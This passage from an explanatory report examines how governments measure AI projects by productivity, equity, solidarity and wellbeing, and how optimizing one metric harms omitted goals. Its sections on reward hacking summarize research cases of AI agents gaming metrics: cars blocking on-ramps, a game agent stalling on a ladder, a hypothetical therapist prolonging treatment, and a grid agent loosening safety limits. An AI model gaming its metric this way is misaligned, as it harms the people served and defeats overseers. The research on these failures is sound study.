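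- **Giving.** The polling company Gallup asks whether, in the past month, people have donated money to a charity, helped a stranger who needed help, or volunteered time to an organisation.
- **Trust.** The World Values Survey and its European counterpart ask whether "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be careful in dealing with people".
- **Support.** Gallup asks whether people have friends or relatives they can count on in times of trouble.

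The index is the average of its components, each scaled from 0 to 1. The OECD, which uses the same questions about giving, points out that they don't cover how much money people gave or how many hours they volunteered. Someone who gives £1 therefore counts the same as someone who gives £10,000.

In *The societal responses to COVID-19*, Lima de Miranda and Snower (2022) dropped trust from their measure of solidarity and added satisfaction with efforts to deal with the poor, and minority rights. They also separated "inward" solidarity, which is support from friends and family, from "outward" solidarity, which covers the other components. In 2020, Canada scored 0.93 for inward solidarity, 0.57 for outward and 0.75 overall, which is the average of the two. The single question about friends and relatives therefore carries as much weight as all the other components together.

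A royalty scheme for training data would put the sharing principle into practice but might not change anybody's answers to Gallup's survey, whereas an app that got neighbours to help each other would raise the solidarity index even if one company kept all the profits from AI. *Recoupling Economic and Social Progress* (Lima de Miranda and Snower, 2020) shows how much the index can differ from actual sharing. In 2018 South Africa scored higher for solidarity than France, 0.56 against 0.45, although it was much more unequal, with a Gini of 0.63, the highest in the table, against France's 0.34. Public spending may partly replace private giving, which would lower the score of a country that shares through its tax system, but it doesn't have to, since five Nordic countries were in the top ten.

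### Wellbeing

The simplest measure of wellbeing is a survey question that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. One point for one person for one year is a WELLBY, so a project's total is:

WELLBYs = average change in life satisfaction × number of people × years

The Treasury's 2021 wellbeing guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. No newer guidance has replaced it. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update it, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 document and promised only a meeting about possible improvements, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

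The Green Book tells analysts to estimate a service's effect on wellbeing from statistical relationships in past data. They rarely ask people how much the service changed their lives. The data show, for example, that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than people in work, and that lower income explains only part of the gap. This method avoids leading questions, but analysts can mistake a correlation for an effect. If cheerful people volunteer more, the data will make volunteering look better for wellbeing than it is.

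A WELLBY also takes no account of who gains. Moving one person from 2 to 3 counts the same as moving another from 8 to 9, and a tenth of a point for ten people counts the same as either. People who are used to hardship may report fairly high satisfaction, so a government that relied on the question alone could underestimate what they lack.

Governments that budget by wellbeing often use a set of indicators instead, such as health, housing and friendships. To combine these into one number, somebody has to choose weights. In the 2018 SAGE figures, New Zealand came first for solidarity with 0.86 and scored 0.84 for agency. Switzerland came first for agency with 0.94 and scored 0.75 for solidarity. With equal weights, New Zealand leads narrowly, by 0.850 to 0.845. If agency gets two-thirds of the weight, Switzerland leads by 0.88 to 0.85.

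Lima de Miranda and Snower refuse to combine their four indexes because, they argue, a higher income can't make up for loneliness, just as flying at the right altitude can't make up for being short of fuel. A finance minister with one budget still has to choose between projects, and that choice implies weights for the indexes even if nobody writes them down.

### Four AI projects with the same budget

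Suppose a government can afford one of four AI projects, each costing £2 million a year to run. The figures below are invented.

- **Drafting assistant.** 10,000 officials each save 20 hours a year and put the time to good use. Their life satisfaction rises by 0.01 points.
- **Benefits finder.** The tool finds 4,000 adults on half the median income who each claim a further £1,500 a year, or £6 million in total. Each gains 0.15 points of life satisfaction. Taxpayers on middle incomes pay the £6 million, and each pound they lose matters to them 1/2.46 times as much. Staff spend three hours on each new claim.
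- **Waiting-time tool.** Mental-health clinics use it to fill cancelled appointments, so 5,000 patients start treatment three months early and nobody waits longer. They are one point more satisfied during those months. Clerks save 20,000 hours. 500 patients return to work sooner and earn an extra £4,500 each, in a group whose median income is 80% of the national one. 250 patients get back in touch with a friend they can count on.
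- **Volunteer matching.** The tool pairs 3,000 volunteers with 3,000 isolated neighbours, who gain 0.3 points for a year. Half the volunteers were already volunteering elsewhere. Of the neighbours, 2,000 now have someone they can count on. Staff spend two hours vetting each volunteer.

For productivity, the table gives the number of paid staff hours each project frees. For equity, it shows how much the income weights add to the value of any money gained or lost. The solidarity score is the number of people who would newly answer yes to one of the index's questions.

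| Project | Productivity (staff hours freed) | Equity (value added by weights) | Solidarity (people newly answering yes) | Wellbeing (WELLBYs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | **200,000** | £0 | 0 | 100 |
| Benefits finder | −12,000 | **£8.8 million** | 0 | 360 |
| Waiting-time tool | 20,000 | £0.8 million | 250 | **1,250** |
| Volunteer matching | −6,000 | £0 | **3,500** | 900 |

Each project ranks first on one measure, but that depends on the assumptions. If earlier treatment raised satisfaction by 0.7 points instead of 1, volunteer matching would rank first on wellbeing. Some of the zeros depend less on the assumptions because they follow from the definitions. Volunteer matching pays nobody, so it scores zero on a measure of equity that counts only money, even if most of the isolated neighbours are poor.

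Definitions also explain why the waiting-time tool does modestly on productivity. The 500 patients who go back to work add to both the country's output and its working hours, so output per hour hardly changes. The 200,000 hours the drafting assistant saves may never appear in official productivity figures. If the officials use the time to do their work better and the department values its output at cost, neither measured output nor hours worked will change.

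The government could try to rank the four tools by converting everything into pounds. At £30 for an hour of staff time and £13,000 for a WELLBY, the waiting-time tool is worth about £16.9 million, volunteer matching £11.5 million, the drafting assistant £7.3 million and the benefits finder £4.3 million. The drafting assistant would rank above volunteer matching only if a WELLBY were worth less than about £7,700, which is below the Treasury's range.

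The order of the last two is much less certain. If analysts value the benefits finder with income weights instead of WELLBYs, it is worth £8.4 million and ranks above the drafting assistant. They shouldn't add the income-weighted and WELLBY values, because both count the same gain to the same people. The official manual allows either method, so an analyst who favours one of these projects could choose the method that ranks it higher. A minister who wanted only to save cash would put the benefits finder last under either method, since it costs £6 million in payments on top of the £2 million for the tool.

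### How fast each measure moves, and what one system can change

Staff time is the first measure to change when an office adopts an AI tool. The office can measure any change within weeks by logging hours before and after, or by comparing teams that have the tool with teams that don't. This is why trials of AI assistants often report time saved. National productivity figures are far too coarse to show such savings. People in Britain work more than 50 billion hours a year, so the drafting assistant would save about 0.0004% of them.

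National inequality figures change slowly as well as being coarse. America's Gini moved by less than two points in well over a decade, and many things besides technology affected it. Payments to particular people are much easier to trace. The benefits finder's £6 million would appear in the office's own records, and evaluators would only have to work out who would have claimed anyway. Gaps between groups are just as quick to calculate if the office records which group each claimant belongs to.

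The solidarity index comes out once a year, and it can move quickly. Lima de Miranda and Snower found that in 2020 outward solidarity fell by 8.5% in Britain and rose by 6.1% in Japan, but it took a pandemic to cause changes that large. A sample of 4,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly 800,000 adults in Britain. Volunteer matching changed the answers of 3,500 people, too few for a survey of that size to detect.

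Data for the old trust question came out even less often. The World Values Survey runs in waves several years apart, so the index had to use estimates for the years in between. The newer version accepts only data published at least once a year. That requirement is reasonable, but it probably explains why the index no longer includes the trust question, which was central to the subject.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking the index's questions of both the people a project serves and a similar group it hasn't reached yet. The same approach works for life satisfaction if the effect is big enough, because answers vary a lot between people, with a standard deviation of around 2 points. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

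Detecting the waiting-time tool's one-point gain would take 64 patients in each group, as long as evaluators ask them during the three months when only one group has started treatment. Volunteer matching would need about 700 neighbours in each group. The benefits finder would need over 2,800 people in each group, or about 5,700 in total, but it reaches only 4,000. The drafting assistant would need 640,000 officials in each group to detect a gain of 0.01 points, but it has 10,000 users. Its saving in hours, though, would be clear within a month or two. A government that funded only tools whose benefits it could prove quickly would therefore have a strong case for the drafting assistant, and might never find out what the benefits finder did for people's lives.

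## Why does pursuing one metric harm what it leaves out?

A government that pursues one metric can worsen what it doesn't measure, because the measured and unmeasured parts of a job usually draw on the same limited time, money or attention.

Suppose a benefits office has 100 staff hours to divide between speed and accuracy. If it spends *s* hours on speed and *a* hours on accuracy, the true value of its work is √*s* + √*a*. The square roots mean that the first hours spent on either task achieve more than later ones. The government's metric counts only *s*.

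| Hours on speed / accuracy | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 / 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

Pressure to raise the metric helps at first because the office was neglecting speed. It stops helping at a 50/50 split, where an hour is worth the same on either task, and by 80/20 in favor of speed the whole gain is gone. Moving the last hour from accuracy to speed lowers value by almost a full point, even though the metric has by then risen fivefold.

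Extra capacity doesn't solve the problem. If an AI tool did the work of another 100 hours and managers put all 200 into speed, the value would be 14.1, which the office could have achieved with its original 100 hours. Splitting the 200 hours evenly would give a value of 20.

### A worker with several tasks

In the 1980s, American reformers wanted to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents replied that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed when the opponents would be right, and why an employer might do best to pay no bonus.

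In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate times the measured result. The model has three other important conditions:

- All effort comes from one pool, so more effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly to the worker.
- The worker will do a certain amount without a bonus, and doesn't mind how the employer divides it.
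- The unmeasured task is essential. Without it the job is worth nothing, however well the worker does the rest.

Under these conditions, any bonus for the measured task draws all the worker's effort to it, because only that task pays extra, and the job becomes worthless. A worker on a fixed wage is willing to divide their time as the employer asks, so the best bonus rate is zero, even if the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income.

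Few jobs are quite like that. In the staff-hours example, work with no accuracy at all is still worth 10. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for cases where the worker does some of both tasks:

best bonus rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the worker's cost of effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast the cost of each task rises with effort on that task alone. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measure is σ².

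With a perfect measure, σ² is zero and only the top line matters. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. The best bonus rate is 10 if the tasks don't affect each other, 6 if they compete with C₁₂/C₂₂ at 0.5, and 14 if they support each other with a ratio of −0.5. If the tasks compete at the 0.5 ratio and the unmeasured one is worth 20 or more, the employer should pay no bonus, even with a perfect measure of the other task.

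Building contracts seem to fit this pattern. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward finishing on time, but contracts for home remodelling rarely do, even though delays can make a family miserable. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial work is more standardized, so the buyer can check that the builder isn't skimping on quality to save time. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners make frequent design changes, which would void any deadline. If they are right about standardization, a bonus for speed is safer for simple benefit claims, where a supervisor can easily spot mistakes, than for complicated ones.

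Employers can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and give another the rest. A benefits office could reward one team for clearing simple claims and pay a second team a flat salary to handle complicated ones. But it can't assign speed to one team and accuracy to another when the same decision requires both.

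### From workers to software

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI agents. In the paper, λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far an agent's behaviour depends on its evaluation rather than on what its designers want. In the staff-hours example, with equal weights on speed and accuracy, the agent maximizes √s + (1 − λ)√a. At λ = 0.2 it spends 61 hours on speed and 39 on accuracy, for a value just under 14.1. At 0.5 the split is 80/20, and at 0.9 it is 99/1, which lowers the value to 10.9.

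Wang and Huang prove that whenever an evaluation omits some aspect of quality and λ is above zero, the result falls short of the best possible. They call this shortfall inevitable, but it can be very small. It is also measured against an ideal, and at λ = 0.2 the office does better than it did with its original 20/80 split.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the extreme case, software that pursues only its metric. The world's state is s = (s₁, …, s_L), where the L attributes are things people want more of, such as speed and accuracy. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for shared resources. Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ. The software's metric depends on only some of the attributes.

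Theorem 1 concerns software that keeps raising its metric until the world settles in some state s*. For every omitted attribute k:

s*ₖ = bₖ

Everything the metric leaves out ends up at its minimum. If the metric rewards speed but not accuracy, the software can keep raising its score by cutting accuracy and using the freed resources for speed, until accuracy reaches its minimum. This wouldn't happen if accuracy had separate resources that couldn't be used for speed, because cutting it wouldn't raise the score.

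Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", because much depends on how low the minimum is. Suppose the law requires the benefits office to spend at least 30 hours on accuracy. The same push for speed would then stop at 70 hours on speed and 30 on accuracy, for a value of 13.8, which is better than the original 13.4. A simple target with a firm legal minimum can therefore work reasonably well.

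Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an overall loss is certain. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Pursuing any incomplete metric to the end then leaves people's utility below any chosen level. The first condition holds, for example, when the benefits and resource costs of different attributes add up, each attribute has a real cost, and its benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as it grows. In the office, the damage stops at a value of 10 because accuracy can't fall below zero hours, but a claimant's debts have no such limit.

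Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. The total value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the system puts everything into revenue and engagement and the other two drop to zero, those two score about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the total rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began, whichever two attributes the metric includes.

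### Three remedies

One remedy is to stop the software from changing anything its metric omits, so that every gain in the metric is a real gain. This requires knowing what to protect, and the list is long and partly unknown. An office could apply a rough version of this rule to an AI programme by keeping 80 hours for accuracy and working on speed only in the hours the tool saves.

Another remedy is to change the metric regularly. Designers pick the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources, let the software improve them for a while, and then choose again. The benefits office would set a target for speed at 20/80 and drop it at 50/50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings steady improvement if the software wastes no resources, changes things slowly relative to how often the metric is reviewed, and remains open to correction. If it can waste resources,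 it might wreck an omitted attribute for a trivial gain, and the only safe instruction is to switch it off. A target with a distant date, such as Canada's 60% adoption by 2034, works against this remedy unless ministers are willing to revise it.

In theory, combining the two leads to the best possible state. In each round, the software trades off the attributes with the most and least benefit per unit of resources and keeps everything else constant. This requires both sets of assumptions, and officials also need to know how much people value a little more of each attribute, including those nobody measures.

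### When a means becomes an end

Besides leaving something out, a metric can go wrong by rewarding a step toward the final goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a very small example.

An agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay, receiving −1 each period, or go on to the goal, which has a large reward, and then return to the start. If the goal's reward is 100 and the chance of leaving the start is 1 in 100, an agent that always tries to move on receives an average reward of 0.97 per period.

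Now suppose the designers know that the intermediate step leads to the goal and mistakenly give it a reward of 5. Staying there scores 5 per period, while moving on scores about 1.03. The highest-scoring policy is to stay forever, even though its true value is −1 per period, the worst possible average. Even a reward of 1, which is 1% of the prize, would cause this.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make the mistake so harmful: the agent can reach the goal only rarely, and it can repeat a useful but unrewarding step any number of times. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they describe similar behaviour in other settings. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to climb a ladder to collect a key. Its learned reward included credit for getting close, so it stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive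 disorder that earns credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It never moves on to longer periods, because those would cure the patient and end the credit.

The paper doesn't discuss government targets, so it applies to AI adoption only by analogy. Installing an AI tool costs a firm money, and the large gain may come only when the firm reorganizes its work, which is slow and rare. If a government paid firms for each year they used AI, a firm could collect the money indefinitely without reorganizing anything.

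Canada's national adoption rate fits the example less well, because a firm still counts as an AI user after it reorganizes and so loses nothing by doing it. The agency that runs the programme is more likely to keep pursuing adoption alone. Suppose it can spend C$1 million either on signing up 100 new firms or on helping ten existing users reorganize. Only the new firms raise the adoption rate, so an official judged by that rate would choose them every year, even if reorganization did far more for the economy.

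### When is one metric good enough?

Officials usually choose a proxy because it goes along with what they want in ordinary circumstances. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, calculate how far software can depart from ordinary behaviour before that connection stops protecting the goal:

gain in true goal ≥ (gain in metric − √(1 − r²) × D) ÷ r

Both gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the metric and the goal under ordinary behaviour. D is the distance between the new behaviour and ordinary behaviour, measured as the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If the correlation is 0.8, the metric gains 0.5 and the distance is 0.6, the true gain is at least 0.175. At a distance of 1, the goal may still improve, but a gain is no longer guaranteed.

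Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars on a highway had to raise the average speed, but the true goal was shorter journeys. In a pandemic simulation, the metric left out the political damage from restrictions. In a third, software gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and its metric gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to their health. The table shows how badly each system did on its true goal, so lower is better. Each row uses different units.

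| Simulation | Ordinary behaviour | Metric without limits | Metric, close to ordinary behaviour | True goal directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2.28 | 57.38 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Pandemic | 12.26 | 29.57 | 10.24 | 2.65 |
| Insulin | 72.6 | 599.0 | 47.6 | 43.4 |

Without limits, the self-driving cars sped up highway traffic by blocking the on-ramps, leaving the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely. With limits, the same flawed metric led to better results than ordinary behaviour in all three simulations. But those results are for the best type and strength of limit, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true goal. A government office usually has no measure of its true goal. The limits also meant giving up some of the possible improvement. The pandemic simulation achieved only about a fifth of it, compared with more than four-fifths in the other two.

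*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a way to train software against the worst true goal that would still fit the observed correlation. This method has better worst-case results than that of Laidlaw and colleagues. But neither method can offer a guarantee for situations that never arise under ordinary behaviour, and a government that wants AI to transform a service is hoping for many such situations.

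The harm also depends on how wrong the metric can be in extreme cases. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a metric as the true goal plus an error. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, choosing ever higher scores keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation among the top scorers falls towards zero. A loss of correlation therefore does not prove harm. In another case, the error is occasionally enormous and the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so choosing the highest scores drives the goal to its minimum. If benefits offices differ mainly in how well they work, the one that decides the most claims is probably a good one. But if an office can close thousands of claims with an automatic letter, the one that decides the most is probably doing that.

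Sometimes improving the measured good also improves the omitted one. An AI tool that finds missing documents makes decisions both faster and more accurate. Suppose each hour spent on speed also counts as half an hour spent on accuracy. A 100/0 split between speed and accuracy then has a value of 10 + √50, or 17.1, compared with 15.7 at 50/50 and 14.0 at 20/80, so the office should spend all its hours on speed. This holds as long as each hour on speed counts as at least about 0.38 hours on accuracy. With a smaller spillover, the office should keep some hours for accuracy. Before setting a target, officials could estimate the spillover by checking the accuracy of a sample of the fastest decisions.

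*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general version of the pattern in the staff-hours example and calls it Goldilocks' law. Optimizing an imperfect metric to a limited degree can improve on the starting point, but a sufficiently capable optimizer can cause a catastrophe by pursuing it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a power grid operator judges an AI agent partly by the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which risks a far larger blackout. The proof shows that some helpful degree of optimization exists but doesn't give a way to find it. The catastrophe result also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good others are, except perhaps very similar ones. That is a strong assumption for a benefits office, where wrongful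 refusals are much alike.

### Would it be better to have no metric?

Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage is an argument against bonuses, not against measurement. In their model, the employer tells the worker how to divide the time, and the worker does as asked. A fixed wage would help an employer less if staff do little without a bonus, or if the employer doesn't know how to divide the hours. Such an employer could still measure speed to find delays, without tying pay to it.

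In the staff-hours example, the office's work is worth 13.4 with no metric, 14.1 under moderate pressure for speed and 10 under extreme pressure. Moderate pressure is therefore better than no metric, but extreme pressure is worse. The effect also depends on where the office starts. If it spent all 100 hours on accuracy, its work would also be worth only 10, so even the crudest target for speed couldn't make it worse off. DWP had a backlog of claims for disabled children, so it probably had a lot to gain from a push for speed.

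Managers can leave accuracy to experienced caseworkers' judgement, but a predictive model needs a target variable. An office that uses a model can choose only which quantity the model predicts and how much depends on the prediction.

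## How much does the result change when only the metric changes?

Researchers have measured the effect of a metric by changing what the software predicts or maximizes while keeping the people, the data and the type of software the same. They did this in a simulated economy, with an American hospital's patient records, and with US tax agency files. The change made little difference in one version of the simulated economy, but in the tax files it reversed which group the software singled out.

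### One economy, two formulas for welfare

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a small simulated economy and trained a software planner to set its income tax. Four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, and trade them for coins. A worker can also use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house, which pays between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. Every action takes effort, and building a house takes ten times as much as moving one square. Each run lasts ten tax years. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income bands at the start of each year and shares out the revenue equally at the end.

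The workers and the planner learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, with no built-in rules about how to behave. Each worker tries to maximize:

utility = (C^0.77 − 1) ÷ 0.77 − L

C is the worker's coins and L is total effort. The exponent makes each extra coin worth slightly less than the one before. Training the workers and the planner together is unstable because the workers have to adapt to taxes that keep changing. So the workers learned first without taxes and then under largely random ones, before the planner began to optimize.

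The planner maximizes a social welfare function, a formula that turns the situations of many people into one score. Zheng and colleagues tried two:

score 1 = [1 − G × N ÷ (N − 1)] × total income

score 2 = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_N u_N

The first formula multiplies equality by productivity. The part in brackets is equality, where G is the Gini coefficient and N is the number of workers. It is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. The second formula adds up the workers' utilities (u), with weights (w) inversely proportional to income.

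The four people in the earlier Gini example, with incomes from £10,000 to £40,000 and a Gini of 0.25, score 0.667 × £100,000, or about 66,700, under the first formula. If a new tax changed their incomes to £15,000, £20,000, £25,000 and £30,000, total income would fall by a tenth, but the score would rise to about 73,300. Under the second formula, the poorest of the original four would get 48% of the weight and the richest 12%. The second formula also subtracts people's effort. The first ignores effort, so a policy that made everyone work to exhaustion for slightly more income could score well under it.

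Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with three alternatives: no tax, a simplified version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Saez's rates are optimal in a simpler economy, where each person decides once how much to work and nobody's choice affects anyone else. With four workers, the planner beat the Saez tax by over 12% on equality times productivity and by over 8% on weighted utility. With ten workers, the margins were 8.6% and 2%.

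The ranking of the two human-designed taxes often depended on the formula. The Saez tax always beat the federal tax on weighted utility, but the federal tax often beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. This is unsurprising, since Saez derived the rates to maximize a weighted sum of utilities. Still, a finance ministry choosing between them could have called either one better, depending on the formula it used.

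The planner's tax rates changed less predictably. With four workers, rates were similar under both formulas, highest on middle incomes (39 to 160 coins) and lowest just below and above that range. With ten workers, the two formulas led to different tax schedules, and rates were lower overall under equality times productivity. This may be because that formula doesn't count the effort people save as a benefit when high taxes discourage them from working, though Zheng and colleagues consider these economies too complex for intuitive explanations of the rates. A planner maximizing equality times productivity also taxed high incomes at lower rates than low ones when the two most skilled workers lived in the half of the map with the most resources, and at higher rates when they lived in the other half.

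The skilled workers also learned to lower their total tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. This worked because the planner taxed high incomes at lower rates than middling ones. Zheng and colleagues didn't see this under the federal tax, whose rates rise with income.

An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), included a test in which people played the game online for money. In simulation, the AI's tax had beaten the Saez tax by 16% on equality times productivity. With human players, the two taxes did about equally well on that measure, but the AI's tax did better on weighted utility. Whether the AI's advantage carried over to people therefore depended on the metric.

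These economies have no children, illness or public services, and all the tax comes back as equal cash payments. The size of each effect depends on settings such as how much effort building a house takes, so a difference of 8% or 12% is not an estimate for any actual country. The simulation shows that the choice of formula can change which tax looks best, but not which formula a government should prefer. Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready for use in real policy.

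### Predicting cost or illness

American health systems use software to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complicated health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial product used at a large academic hospital. It was not a government system, although government agencies use the same general approach. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

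The product's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but it used the previous year's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 to compare how ill people with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

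The averages for all patients help explain why. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient ones. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White patient, and a model that accurately predicted spending reproduced the difference.

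Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that if patients with the same score were equally ill, whatever their race, the Black share of patients who get extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. Retraining the model on a different target is a more modest change. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* tested it on the hospital data that the original researchers had released, which is partly synthetic to protect patients' privacy.

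The test used three linear models with the same inputs. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic illnesses. Each model was then used to select the 3% of patients with the highest predicted values from a group not used in training. The Black share of the selected patients varied by more than 10 percentage points between models, but the selected patients' share of all costs, all avoidable costs or all illnesses varied by less than 5 points.

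A hospital that cared only about finding expensive patients would therefore have lost fairly little by predicting illness instead. The relative size of the loss depends on the original share of costs. For example, if the top 3% of patients accounted for 20% of all costs, a loss of 5 percentage points would be a quarter of that share.

An office doesn't have to settle on a single target. It can combine several predictions into one score:

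score = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + α₃ŷ₃

Each ŷ is a prediction on a common scale, and the weights α add up to 1. Suppose patient A scores 2.0 for cost and 0.5 for illness, while patient B scores 0.8 and 1.9. A ranks above B only if cost gets more than about 54% of the weight. In the hospital data, the mixture that selected the most Black patients put 95% of the weight on illness, 5% on total cost and none on avoidable cost. It still did reasonably well at finding patients who were expensive or ill.

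Mixing targets can also pick out people whom no single target would select. In an artificial test, the group that researchers wanted to reach was mostly middle-aged. One target favoured the young and another the old, but a suitable mixture favoured the middle-aged.

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* searched all possible weights for patients who would get a place under some weights but not others. Nearly 5% of patients in a subset of the data were in this position. When the researchers instead kept one target and compared all the models that were almost as accurate as the best one, the outcome changed for only about 1% to 2% of patients, depending on the target. Changing what the model predicts would therefore have affected more patients than switching between similarly accurate models.

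When the programme had room for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected got a place under every set of weights. A hospital could enrol those patients automatically and ask doctors to decide about the rest, whose place depends on a value judgement.

Some public bodies already combine several targets. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool that prioritizes homeless people for housing adds up three predictions for the next 12 months: inpatient mental-health care, a jail booking, and at least four emergency-room visits. None of these predictions measures how long someone has been homeless.

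Illness is also only a proxy, because the hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. But a patient with six conditions and an attentive family may gain less from a nurse's calls than one with three conditions who lives alone.

### Which tax returns to audit

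The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has used models since the 1970s to help choose whom to audit. It also audits a small random sample of taxpayers almost line by line. Researchers can use these random audits, about 72,000 for 2010 to 2014, to test different targets fairly. They couldn't do this with ordinary audits, which only reveal mistakes on returns the IRS had already decided to check.

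In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) trained models on the random audits and used each to select 0.644% of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million a year. One model predicted whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and another predicted the amount understated. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

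| | Predicting whether tax is understated | Predicting by how much |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid tax found | $3.05 billion | $10.22 billion |
| Cost of the audits | $0.08 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Audits that find no significant error | 3.5% | 23.3% |
| Who gets audited | mostly people on lower-middle and middle incomes, nobody in the top fifth | mostly people on high incomes |

The model that predicted whether tax was understated tended not to select rich people because its predictions about them were less certain, although random audits show that they understate their tax more often and by larger amounts. Predicting the amount understated instead more than tripled the money found. It also raised the number of people audited each year who had made no significant error from 39,000 to about 262,000, and an audit takes an honest taxpayer's time and money and causes worry. An agency that judged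 itself by the accuracy of its audits would prefer the model that predicted only whether tax was understated.

When the models predicted whether tax was understated, the one that was better at this task found less money. An older and simpler method, similar to what the IRS has used in the past, found $6.07 billion, twice as much as a random forest. The random forest led to fewer fruitless audits (3.5% against 12.8%) because it concentrated on smaller mistakes that were easier to predict.

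Black and colleagues also tried to correct the model with fairness rules while keeping its target. A rule that audit rates must never fall as income rises cost only about $50 million in revenue, but the model only just met it, auditing everyone from the fourth income decile up at the same rate. Another rule, that people who had understated their tax must face the same chance of an audit at every income, cut the money found to $0.69 billion. Changing the target moved more audits to high incomes than either rule did, and it raised revenue.

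Those comparisons hold the number of audits constant. When the budget is fixed instead, at $125 million (Black and colleagues' estimate of the average annual cost of the audits), the model that predicted amounts found $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the model that predicted errors. It found less because it selected expensive audits, and the budget covered only a small number of them.

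Selecting people by return on investment, the predicted yield per dollar of audit cost, shifted the audits almost entirely to low earners. An audit in the top income tenth can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind, which is often just a letter asking for documents. The IRS would find an estimated $21.1 billion this way, but that is probably much too high, because the estimate combines unpaid tax found in line-by-line examinations with the cost of ordinary audits, many of them done by mail.

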